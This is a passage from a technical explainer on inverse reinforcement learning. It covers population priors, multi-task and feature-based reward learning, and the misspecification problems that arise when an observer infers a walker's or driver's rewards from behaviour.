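With four trials, the population average gets three quarters of the weight in the estimate. An estimate from the four trials alone would have a standard error of 0.17, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.087. An observer who knew nothing about other people would need 16 trials to be as precise.

The saving is 12 trials, however many the observer records, so it matters a great deal with four trials per person but hardly at all with 200. The saving is smaller when people are less alike. If their weights had a variance of 0.12 instead of 0.01, it would be only one trial.

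### A walker unlike the rest

Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. It makes the observer's estimates more accurate for typical people and less accurate for unusual ones. The last column of the table shows the average estimate for a walker who loves spheres and has a true weight of 0.7.

| Trials | Standard error, own trials only | Posterior standard deviation with the population | Average estimate when the true weight is 0.7 |
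|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.096 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.087 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

After four trials, the estimate is too low by 0.3 on average, more than three times the posterior uncertainty. In the assumed population, only about one person in 16,000 is this far from the average, so the observer attributes most of the walker's enthusiasm to chance. More trials slowly correct the error.

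Such people are rare if the assumed population is right. With four trials each, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error for anyone within about 0.22 of the average, which covers 39 people in 40. But an observer who studies individuals may be most interested in the people outside that range.

One remedy is to allow for several kinds of people. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) does this with a Dirichlet process, the same kind of prior that Michini and How used to sort decisions into subgoals. Choi and Kim use it to sort whole demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward, and an unusual walker can start a new group. However, demonstrations in one group don't help estimate another group's reward, even if the two groups differ only in how much they value spheres.

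Another remedy is a population distribution with heavier tails, which makes unusual people less improbable and so pulls their estimates less toward the average. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior of this kind, though not for a population. They put a second prior on the mean and spread of each reward weight's prior instead of fixing them. Averaging over the possible means and spreads turns a normal prior into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails.

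Despite its name, the 2014 method doesn't transfer anything from one person to another. Its main real-world test used 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis and inferred a single set of weights for road types, speed limits and turns for all the drivers. The method predicted their turns and routes better than the alternatives, including an ordinary Bayesian method. It also infers η instead of fixing it. On grids where the expert never made a mistake, it inferred an η well above the 1 that the ordinary method assumed, and its policies lost less reward. An observer can therefore get more out of the same demonstrations without data from anyone else.

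### Estimating the population

The calculations so far assume that the population is known, but an observer has to estimate it from the same noisy trials. With 25 walkers and four trials each, as in one condition of the walking study, measurement error might give each person's average a variance of 0.03, and real differences between people might add 0.01, for a total of 0.04. An estimate of this total from 25 people would have a standard error of about 0.012.

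The observer would therefore estimate the real variance between people as 0.01, give or take 0.012. People might be identical, in which case pooling their data would be right, or they might vary so much that the population data is worth only five or six trials. The population's average is easier to estimate, with a standard error of 0.04.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) handles this uncertainty with a *hyperprior*, a probability distribution over possible populations. The observer uses the demonstrations to update the hyperprior, then averages over the populations that remain plausible. The demonstrations can come from different people doing the same task or from one person doing different tasks. Each person's rewards are positive and sum to one, and the model infers a separate η for each person.

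They tested the method on random simulated tasks, with one demonstration of 50 decisions per task. With 20 tasks, a model with a single reward for all of them already found better policies than the demonstrators', and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. With more tasks, the hierarchical model improved while the single-reward model slowly got worse. They also compared Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk, but they show the losses only as curves.

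These results support the idea under favourable conditions, because the simulation drew its tasks from the kind of population the model assumes. Every task had 50 decisions, so the experiment shows that accuracy improved with the same number of decisions per task, but not how many decisions the other tasks could replace.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many people the observer wants to study. The 25 walkers in the example supply 100 trials. Even if these trials determined the population exactly, they would save only 12 trials per new walker, so the observer would have to study nine new walkers to save more than 100. If the observer wants to study the original 25 walkers, their existing trials can improve each person's estimate without extra recordings.

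### Two demonstrations and two thousand others

*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) measured how many demonstrations of a new task a program needs after learning related ones. The experiment used a nine-by-nine grid whose squares contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. One simulated agent liked silver and was indifferent to gold, another liked gold and was indifferent to silver, and a third liked both. All three felt the same about dirt, grass and lava. The program did not know what the squares contained and had to infer a separate reward for each square.

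The method adds a penalty to maximum entropy IRL:

(λ/2) × (squared distance between this task's rewards and the average over tasks)

This has the same effect as assuming a normal population with variance 1/λ. The program estimates the population's average, and the researcher sets its variance by choosing λ.

The program received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and a few from a third. With two demonstrations from the third agent, it found a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run it needed only one. Without the other agents' demonstrations, it needed at least 50 in the best run, and several runs still produced policies with negative total reward after 100.

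The other agents' demonstrations had already shown which squares to avoid, so the new demonstrations mainly had to show which metal the agent liked. Without them, the program failed on both agents who liked only one metal. Pooling all the demonstrations also failed on these two agents, because a few demonstrations from one agent have little influence among 2,000 from the others.

The program used 2,002 demonstrations in total, whereas learning the task on its own might have taken 50 or 100. If each new task would otherwise take 100, the demonstrations saved would equal the initial 2,000 after about 20 new tasks. Gleave and Habryka always supplied 1,000 from each of the other agents, so a much smaller number might have worked just as well.

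The choice of λ matters too. The researchers tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and used the best, 0.1, for the main comparison. With few demonstrations, results varied widely between runs at 0.01, where the other tasks had little influence, and at 1, where they probably had too much. All three values gave near-optimal results after 20 demonstrations. A poor choice of λ could therefore reduce the advantage from 2 demonstrations against 50 to about 20 against 50.

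A neural-network version for larger problems was less successful. In a simulation, a car had to reach one of two flags and avoid the other. When the target flag was always on the same side, a handful of demonstrations was enough without any earlier tasks, so learning from earlier tasks could not save many. When the side changed from run to run, the basic IRL method failed even with 100 demonstrations, and it still failed after learning from a related task.

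### Practising before watching

Earlier experience can come from practice instead of demonstrations. In *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), a program first practises several tasks in a simulator, with the rewards supplied, and then watches an expert pursue a goal that was not among those tasks.

During practice the program learns a set of reward features that all the tasks share, and weights for each task. It also learns *successor features*, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after an action. Suppose a step will lead a walker to a sphere two steps later and a cube three steps later. With a γ of 0.9, the successor features are 0.81 for spheres and about 0.73 for cubes. If spheres are worth 1 and cubes −0.4, the step's Q-value is 0.81 − 0.4 × 0.73, or about 0.52. For a different walker, only the weights need to change.

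This is very similar to the modular method's tables of unit-reward Q-values, except that the program learns the features instead of getting them from the researcher. The tables also don't account for the different steps that a walker with new weights would take later. Abdulhai and colleagues correct this by letting the program adjust the successor features as it fits the demonstrations.

The method was tested on a fruit-picking game and two driving simulations. In the game, the program trained on picking one colour of fruit at a time, then received demonstrations from an expert who wanted 80% red fruit and 20% orange. In all three settings, the method outperformed the final results of three other methods while using about a third as many demonstrations or fewer. On the driving tasks, its reward estimates after one demonstration were more accurate than the other methods' estimates at any point.

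The saving came partly from practice and partly from how the program used the demonstrations. Without any practice, it still matched or beat the three other methods in the game and in one of the driving simulations, but it did poorly in the other simulation, where cars merge onto a roundabout. Even the full method did not master the fruit-picking game. After 10,000 demonstrations, its policy still earned 15 less than the expert's 40.

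The earlier data here are practice runs on three tasks for the fruit game and ten for driving. Abdulhai and colleagues do not state how many steps the practice took, but they note that simulated practice costs much less than human demonstrations. Someone must still build the simulator and choose practice tasks that resemble the goals the expert might have. Choosing those tasks involves an assumption about the reward, much as choosing modules does.

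### Information about the person or the task

An observer may know something about a new walker before the first trial. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for learning how the reward depends on a *context*, such as the condition of a patient whom a doctor is treating. The method can then predict the reward in a new context without demonstrations there. The paper tests it on treatment records of patients with sepsis.

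In the walking example, the context could be a person's age and height. If these accounted for half the variance in people's sphere weights, the remaining variance would be 0.005, and knowledge of the population would be worth 24 trials instead of 12. But the observer would need data from enough earlier walkers to learn how age and height affect the weights.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses two levels of context. One code identifies the task and stays the same throughout a run, while others identify the routines that the agent switches between. Tasks can then share routines, so a demonstration of one task may help with another.

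### Teaching one feature at a time

Someone willing to help can teach a program what matters before demonstrating the task. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. A single demonstration would also fit a preference for keeping the cup upright or for curved movements.

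Their method, which extends a 2021 conference paper, uses *feature traces*. The person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature "close to the laptop" is strongest, then moves it away until the distance feels safe. Each state should have less of the feature than the one before. A trace of 31 states therefore provides 465 ordered pairs, and a neural network learns to give the earlier state in each pair the higher value. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 465 independent comparisons would.

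Simple features, such as distance from the laptop or the table, needed only about four traces from someone who knew the method. A more complicated feature involving the space between two objects needed more. Twelve newcomers taught three features in a simulator with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, although all twelve had a technical background.

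The researchers then compared this with learning the whole reward at once. The robot already had two features and lacked a third that mattered. One program learned the missing feature from ten traces, then learned how to weight it from a person's corrective pushes on the arm. The other used ten full demonstrations to train a neural network for the whole reward, which also took the two existing features as inputs. The demonstrations averaged 61 states each and the traces 31, so the whole-reward program had about twice as many recorded states. The program that learned the feature separately still came closer to the true reward, including in positions far from its training data.

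Teaching every feature from scratch was harder. Bobu and colleagues report that their method still usually did better, but its advantage was less clear when newcomers had taught the features in the simulator. The effort also grows with the number of features, so someone teaching three features at ten traces each must provide 30 traces before the first demonstration.

These results are good evidence that people teach more with the same effort when each input answers a single question. But the method needs a teacher who knows which features matter and can demonstrate them. The walkers in the virtual room, for example, may not have known why they went around the irrelevant cubes.

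*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) applies the same idea to choices between objects. People compare whole objects and also compare two settings of a single feature. Comparing features may not work when the preference does not break down into parts. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### Shared features for users of language models

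Companies that personalize language models also have many users but little data from each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both represent each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features. Each method learns the features from many people, so it only has to estimate a few weights for a new user.

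The data in this work are preference comparisons, in which a user sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual likelihood for such a choice is the Boltzmann likelihood with two options:

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ wₖ(φₖ(x) − φₖ(y))))

Here φₖ(x) is the amount of feature k in answer x, and wₖ is the user's weight for it. If one feature were brevity, a user with a weight of 2 would choose the answer with one more unit of brevity 88% of the time, other things being equal.

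Comparisons have some advantages over demonstrations. The formula contains no Q-values, so the program needs no planning or model of the environment. The system can also choose which answers to show. If short answers are usually informal, it can offer a short formal answer against a long informal one to find out which quality the user cares about. Someone who only records walkers has to wait for a scene that separates the features, such as one where a sphere stands apart from the cubes.

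However, a user who picks between two finished answers reveals nothing about discounting, or about how they would give up something now for something better later. When both answers respond to the same question, any part of the reward that depends only on the question also cancels out, so an observer cannot tell from these comparisons whether the user values help with taxes more than help with cooking.

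A number of comparisons does not convert into a number of demonstrations either, because the two can provide different amounts of information. A choice between two answers provides at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while a choice among eight steps provides up to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A crossing of 20 steps could therefore provide as much information as 60 comparisons, though a walker who simply follows the path provides far less. If a language model adapts to a new user after ten comparisons, a modular model may need more or fewer than ten crossings to describe a new walker.

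## When does a modular model give the wrong answer?

Modules, subgoals, populations and shared features all save demonstrations by ruling out or disfavouring most rewards in advance. If the walker's true reward is among those ruled out, the model is *misspecified*, and more crossings make the observer more certain of a wrong answer. The posterior can become very narrow, whereas when the layout confounds two weights it stays wide, so the observer can see that something is unresolved.

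### A sphere that counts only after another

Suppose a gold sphere is worth nothing to a walker until they collect a silver one, and 1 after that. The modular model assumes that each module's reward depends only on its own state. The gold module's state does not include the silver sphere, so the model has to give the gold sphere the same reward throughout the crossing.

The observer records equal numbers of decisions from before and after the walker collects the silver sphere. In each decision, the walker steps either into the gold sphere or away from it, nothing else favours either step, and η is 2. The walker steps into the gold sphere 50% of the time before collecting the silver sphere and 88% of the time afterwards. A model with a single reward for the gold sphere must predict the same percentage for both periods. Its best fit is the average, 69%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.40.

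After 400 decisions, the posterior is centred on 0.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 decisions. By then, the observer has practically ruled out both 0 and 1, the only two values the gold sphere ever has.

A *posterior predictive check* can reveal this fault. The observer draws rewards from the posterior, simulates the walker's choices with them, and compares the simulated choices with the recorded ones. The mismatch appears when the observer compares the share of steps into the gold sphere separately for the periods before and after the silver sphere. The overall share will match because the reward was fitted to it. With 200 decisions in each half, the simulated shares would vary around 69% by about 3 percentage points, so observed shares of 50% and 88% are each almost six standard deviations away.

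The check works only if the observer thinks to split the record at the silver sphere. Someone who suspects that parts of a task interact can split the record by, for example, what the walker has already collected, how late in the crossing it is, or which other objects are near.

A missing module causes a different error. Suppose a walker likes spheres a little, with a weight of 0.2, and dislikes being near walls, with a weight of 0.4. Most spheres are in the middle of the room, so a step towards a sphere is often also a step away from a wall. A model with no wall module attributes part of the wall avoidance to a liking for spheres. If the two modules' Q-value differences have a correlation of 0.5 and similar spreads, and the walker is nearly indifferent between actions, the estimated sphere weight is about 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, twice the true value.

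Predictions for a *held-out layout*, one the observer did not use for fitting, can reveal this, but only if the layout differs from the old pattern. In a room with most spheres beside the walls, the correlation might be −0.5, and the walker would behave as if spheres were worth nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on new layouts, but if these all had most spheres in the middle, a model without walls could have passed every time.

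### When does a larger model catch up?

A slightly wrong model can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Suppose the modular model's wrong assumptions make it lose 0.05 nats per decision even at the best setting of its six parameters. The model then typically gives the walker's actual step about 95% of its true probability, and more data will not reduce this loss.

The alternative is a model with a separate value for each of the 363 module states. Assume that it can describe the walker exactly, so that its only disadvantage is having more to learn. The total cost of learning d parameters grows as (d/2) ln T, so the cost at the next decision is about d/(2T). The larger model has 357 extra parameters and starts to predict better when

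357 / (2T) = 0.05

which gives a T of 3,570. The larger model therefore overtakes the modular one after roughly 3,600 decisions, or 12 trajectories of 300.

This is a large-sample approximation. At the crossover, the data contain only about 30 decisions per module state on average, and far fewer for some states. The formula ignores this unevenness. A well-chosen prior would make the crossover come earlier, and a walker who rarely visits some states would delay it.

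The result also depends on what is wrong with the modular model. The 363 values could correct a badly shaped reward within one module, such as a dislike of cubes that extends further than the observer assumed. They could not represent the gold sphere, because each value depends on the state of only one module. A model with a value for every joint state could represent it, but would need about 1.77 million values. By the same formula, its crossover would come at nearly 18 million decisions, or 59,000 trajectories.

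An observer who knows what the model is missing can do much better by adding only that. Giving the gold sphere one reward before the silver sphere and another after it adds a single parameter. If this removes a loss of 0.05 nats, the expanded model does better than the original after about 10 decisions, although the approximation is very rough for so few decisions.

To choose between sets of modules, the observer can compare their *marginal likelihoods*. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to the whole record, averaged over its prior. This averaging penalises a model for parameters it did not need. In the gold-sphere example, the second reward improves the fit by about 36 nats over 400 decisions and the penalty is about 3 nats, so the net gain of about 33 nats would be overwhelming evidence for including it.

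The marginal likelihood can be slow to favour a much larger model. Its logarithm is minus the total log loss from predicting the decisions one after another, so a model's poor early predictions continue to count against it. The next table shows how this affects the choice between models with 6 and 363 parameters.

| Loss per decision from wrong assumptions | Larger model predicts the next decision better after | Larger model has the lower total loss after |
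|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 17,850 decisions (60 trajectories) | about 220,000 (730 trajectories) |
| 0.05 nats | 3,570 (12 trajectories) | about 37,600 (125 trajectories) |
| 0.2 nats | about 890 (3 trajectories) | about 8,000 (27 trajectories) |

With a loss of 0.05 nats, an observer who had between 12 and 125 trajectories and chose by marginal likelihood would keep the modular model, even though the other model already predicted new steps better. For prediction, it is safer to compare the models on crossings that neither was fitted to.

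The observer can compromise between the two models by using a prior that favours the modular reward but permits departures from it. For example, the observer could add a correction to each of the 363 module states and give each correction a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Suppose each decision provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the correction for the state it occurs in.

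After one trajectory, a typical module state has had 2.5 decisions, and the estimate includes only about 2% of any true correction, so the model is still almost purely modular. After 100 decisions in a state, the estimate includes half of the correction, and after 1,000 it includes 91%. If the modules were right, permitting corrections raises the observer's total log loss by only about 4 or 5 nats over the first 300 decisions. But the prior has to permit the right kind of departure from the modular model, which for the gold sphere would mean corrections for combinations of modules, such as "gold sphere near, silver sphere already collected".

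### Two spheres on opposite sides

A modular model can predict the wrong steps even when no module is missing and every reward is correct, because adding up Q-values from separate plans does not give the Q-values of the whole task.

Suppose two spheres, each worth 1, lie five steps away from a walker on opposite sides, and γ is 0.9. A step towards one sphere leaves it four steps away and the other six. The walker can also wait. Adding the values of the two spheres gives

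- 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ = 1.188 for a step towards one sphere
- 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁵ = 1.181 for waiting

But nobody can walk towards both spheres at once. A walker who plans to collect both has to reach one and then walk ten steps back to the other. The Q-values for that plan are

- 0.9⁴ + 0.9¹⁴ = 0.885 for a step towards one sphere
- 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵ = 0.796 for waiting

The real advantage of setting off is 0.088, over 13 times the 0.007 that the sum gives. If η is 20, a walker who plans the whole trip will wait only 8% of the time, but the sum predicts 30%. An observer who uses the sum will therefore mistake a decisive walker for a nearly indifferent one.

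The fit can compensate only by distorting something else, such as by raising the reward to about 13.5 per sphere. If the discount factor can also vary, a γ of about 0.67 and a reward of 4 work better, because the gap between the two summed values is largest at that γ. The observer would then wrongly conclude both that the walker loves spheres and that it hardly cares about distant ones. The new values also wouldn't suit other scenes. When both spheres lie in the same direction along a line, the two plans agree, so the sum is correct without inflated rewards.

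Laroche and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which the summed values favour doing nothing. Suppose the walker in the earlier room values both exits at 1 and may also wait. Leaving ends the crossing, so each exit has a Q-value of 1. Waiting has a Q-value of 0.9, because the walker can still use one exit afterwards. But each module's value for waiting is calculated as if the walker will use that module's exit, so the two values sum to 1.8. With an η of 20, the real walker waits about 6% of the time, but the summed model predicts waiting almost every time. Raising the rewards makes this prediction worse.

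Laroche and colleagues call such states *attractors*, and found one in a maze game with 76 positions, two ghosts and up to 75 pieces of fruit. They gave each possible fruit position its own module. With a γ of 0.9 and separate planning, the game's character went to the centre of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a γ of 0.4, it played almost perfectly because it headed for the nearest fruit, which is a good strategy in this game. They prove that attractors cannot occur if moves are reversible, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(A − 1), where A is the number of actions. For the 16 directions in the walking study, that limit is about 0.07. The average discount factors Zhang and colleagues inferred for the three-part task were between 0.68 and 0.94, so this guarantee does not cover them.

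### Why the on-policy result does not help

Summed Q-values can be exact, provided all the modules evaluate the same policy, because the expected total of several rewards is then the sum of their expected totals. For example, if both modules evaluate a policy of going right first and then left, the right-hand sphere contributes 0.9⁴ and the left-hand one 0.9¹⁴, which add up to the correct value of 0.885.

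Russell and Zimdars' guarantee for Sarsa depends on this condition. Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, so every module evaluates what the whole agent actually does.

Rothkopf and Ballard cite this result, but it does not apply to their precomputed tables, because each table gives values for a different policy, the one that is best for that table's module.

The simulations would not have exposed the problem, because the avatar appears to have learned its modules from the same kind of separate optimal values that the observer then used. Its choices therefore matched the summed model even where a better planner would have chosen differently.

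Laroche and colleagues prove that on-policy modules lead to the best overall policy when each module receives the full state. The proof no longer holds when modules receive only part of it. For example, a module that receives only the position of the left-hand sphere has no information about whether the walker is about to go right for another one, so it has to average over both cases. In the maze game, the on-policy version still played almost as well as the best version, but it struggled to collect the last pieces of fruit because the character reacted too strongly to distant ghosts.

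But if people just add up a few simple values, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, then the summed model describes them correctly and a model with perfect joint planning is misspecified. Two equally distant spheres on opposite sides would be a good test, because the two theories predict very different amounts of hesitation.

If people do plan ahead, the observer can plan jointly over a few nearby objects and use modules for the rest. A program can easily check all 120 possible orders for collecting five spheres, but there are about 479 million for all 12 spheres in the virtual room.

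### Drivers who overlook the ice

A model can have the right reward and planning method but wrongly assume that the person notices everything. If a walker values the gold sphere at 1 throughout but notices it at only half of the decisions, the observer sees the same percentages as before and again infers a reward of 0.40, which understates how much the walker values the sphere.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study this problem with simulated drivers. Their driver first decides which objects to attend to and then plans as if no others existed. The probability of attending to a set of objects C is proportional to

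exp(V(C) − number of objects in C + bias)

where V(C) is the total reward the driver would really get by planning with only those objects in mind. The bias term makes some kinds of object easier to notice or to ignore.

In the simplest setting, the driver gains 100 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the run. On a patch of ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a bias of −10 for each ice patch loses 11 in all by attending to one. Ignoring a patch between cones loses about 0.4 × 10, or 4, so the driver ignores it. Ignoring a patch between parked cars loses about 0.4 × 200, or 80, because a crash also means missing the goal, so the driver attends to it. With a bias of −100, the driver ignores both patches.

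The researchers then tried to explain such a driver by reward alone. They generated 100 trajectories from a driver with the moderate bias and gave an IRL method the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars. The method could add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the discount factor and the amount of random choice. The best fit was still much noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had used two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy used the first and largely avoided the second.

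This shows that a few plausible extra rewards may not be able to imitate limited attention. By Cao and colleagues' formula, however, a separate reward for every action in every state can reproduce any set of action probabilities, including this driver's. But such a reward would make some ice attractive, and a program that used it on another road might drive toward the ice.

Attention can be inferred if the reward is known. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recorded 125 trajectories from each, spread over 25 road layouts. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well. The bias about parked cars was harder because hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of bias. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic scenes, the method needed at least 80 trajectories, or 12 minutes of driving,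 from each simulated driver.

These tests assume that the driver attends to the same objects for a whole run, and they do not infer rewards and attention together. A walker's behavior can distinguish the two explanations if attention lasts for a while. A walker who overlooks a sphere ignores it for a whole stretch of the crossing, while one who values it at 0.40 wavers at every step. A posterior predictive check could compare the lengths of these stretches. Gaze is more direct evidence, and the walking experiment tracked people's eyes and bodies.

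### Mistaken beliefs and the wrong discount factor

People also plan with false beliefs. In the virtual room, cubes vanish on contact and do no harm, but a walker may go around them as if they were solid. An observer who plans with the room's true transition function will infer that the walker dislikes cubes. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues inferred some weight for cubes even when the instructions made them irrelevant. In the slides for their paper, Banerjee and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between the person's and the observer's transition functions as a general limitation of IRL. An experimenter can test for it by letting people walk through a few cubes first, since that experience should weaken a false belief but not a real dislike.

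*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far behaviour can depart from the assumed rule before an observer infers a wrong reward. Some departures are harmless, such as a wrong η when the rewards are unrestricted. A wrong transition function or discount factor is more dangerous, because it can change which policy is optimal under the inferred reward.

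An observer who assumes the wrong γ can reverse the walker's ranking of two objects. Suppose a blue sphere is worth 1 and lies two steps away, and a green sphere is worth 1.1 and lies four steps away. With a γ of 0.9, the walker prefers the blue one by 0.81 − 1.1 × 0.656, or 0.088. An observer who knows η and the blue sphere's value but assumes a γ of 0.99 will explain the same preference by inferring that the green sphere is worth only 0.93. An apprentice who relies on that estimate will fetch the blue sphere when the two are equally far away, although the walker values the green one more. Watching the same choice more often narrows the estimate around 0.93 but doesn't correct it.

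Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Most records may lead to smaller errors, and a modular model with known reward locations excludes many of the strange rewards that make large errors possible. But the ranking was still wrong in the example with two spheres, where the locations were known and only one value was unknown.

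Inferring γ for each module, as Zhang and colleagues do, removes this error when the record includes choices at several distances. Otherwise, the observer can leave crossings with unusually near or distant objects out of the fit and test the predictions on them. If the spheres were equally distant, the observer who assumed γ = 0.99 would predict blue, but the walker would choose green.

### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

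Attention, beliefs and discounting are all parts of how a person turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer this process together with the reward by relying on a preference for simple explanations.

They call the process a *planner*, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees the policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, unlike the ambiguity that a new environment can resolve.

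Consider a walker who avoids cubes. At least four explanations fit perfectly:

- The walker dislikes cubes and plans sensibly.
- The walker loves cubes and always picks the worst action for getting them.
- The walker values nothing and simply follows a fixed rule that happens to go around cubes.
- The walker values each step for its own sake, whatever that step happens to be, and never looks ahead.

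The first two explanations are equally simple, because the second reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. In the modular model, this means changing the sign of η and of every weight, which leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. The last two may be simpler than the first because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible account of a real person also has to specify that person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and conclude that preferring short programs would favour the degenerate explanations.

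They prove that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex, and support this with evidence such as how often people disagree about what counts as rational. They also prove that a reward and its opposite are about equally simple. This is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because an apprentice that picked the wrong sign would do the reverse of what the person wanted.

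So a modular model's small number of weights is no evidence that the weights are values. The observer infers values from the fit by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer, which a positive η expresses. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and they think a few of them might be enough to determine the rest from the data. They also warn against assuming too much, citing work by Milli and colleagues in which a misspecified model of human reward led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

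Some evidence for these assumptions can come from outside the recorded steps, such as from the instructions in the walking experiment. Walkers avoided cubes more when told to, which supported the ordinary reading of their behaviour over the reversed one, provided that they understood the instruction and wanted to follow it.
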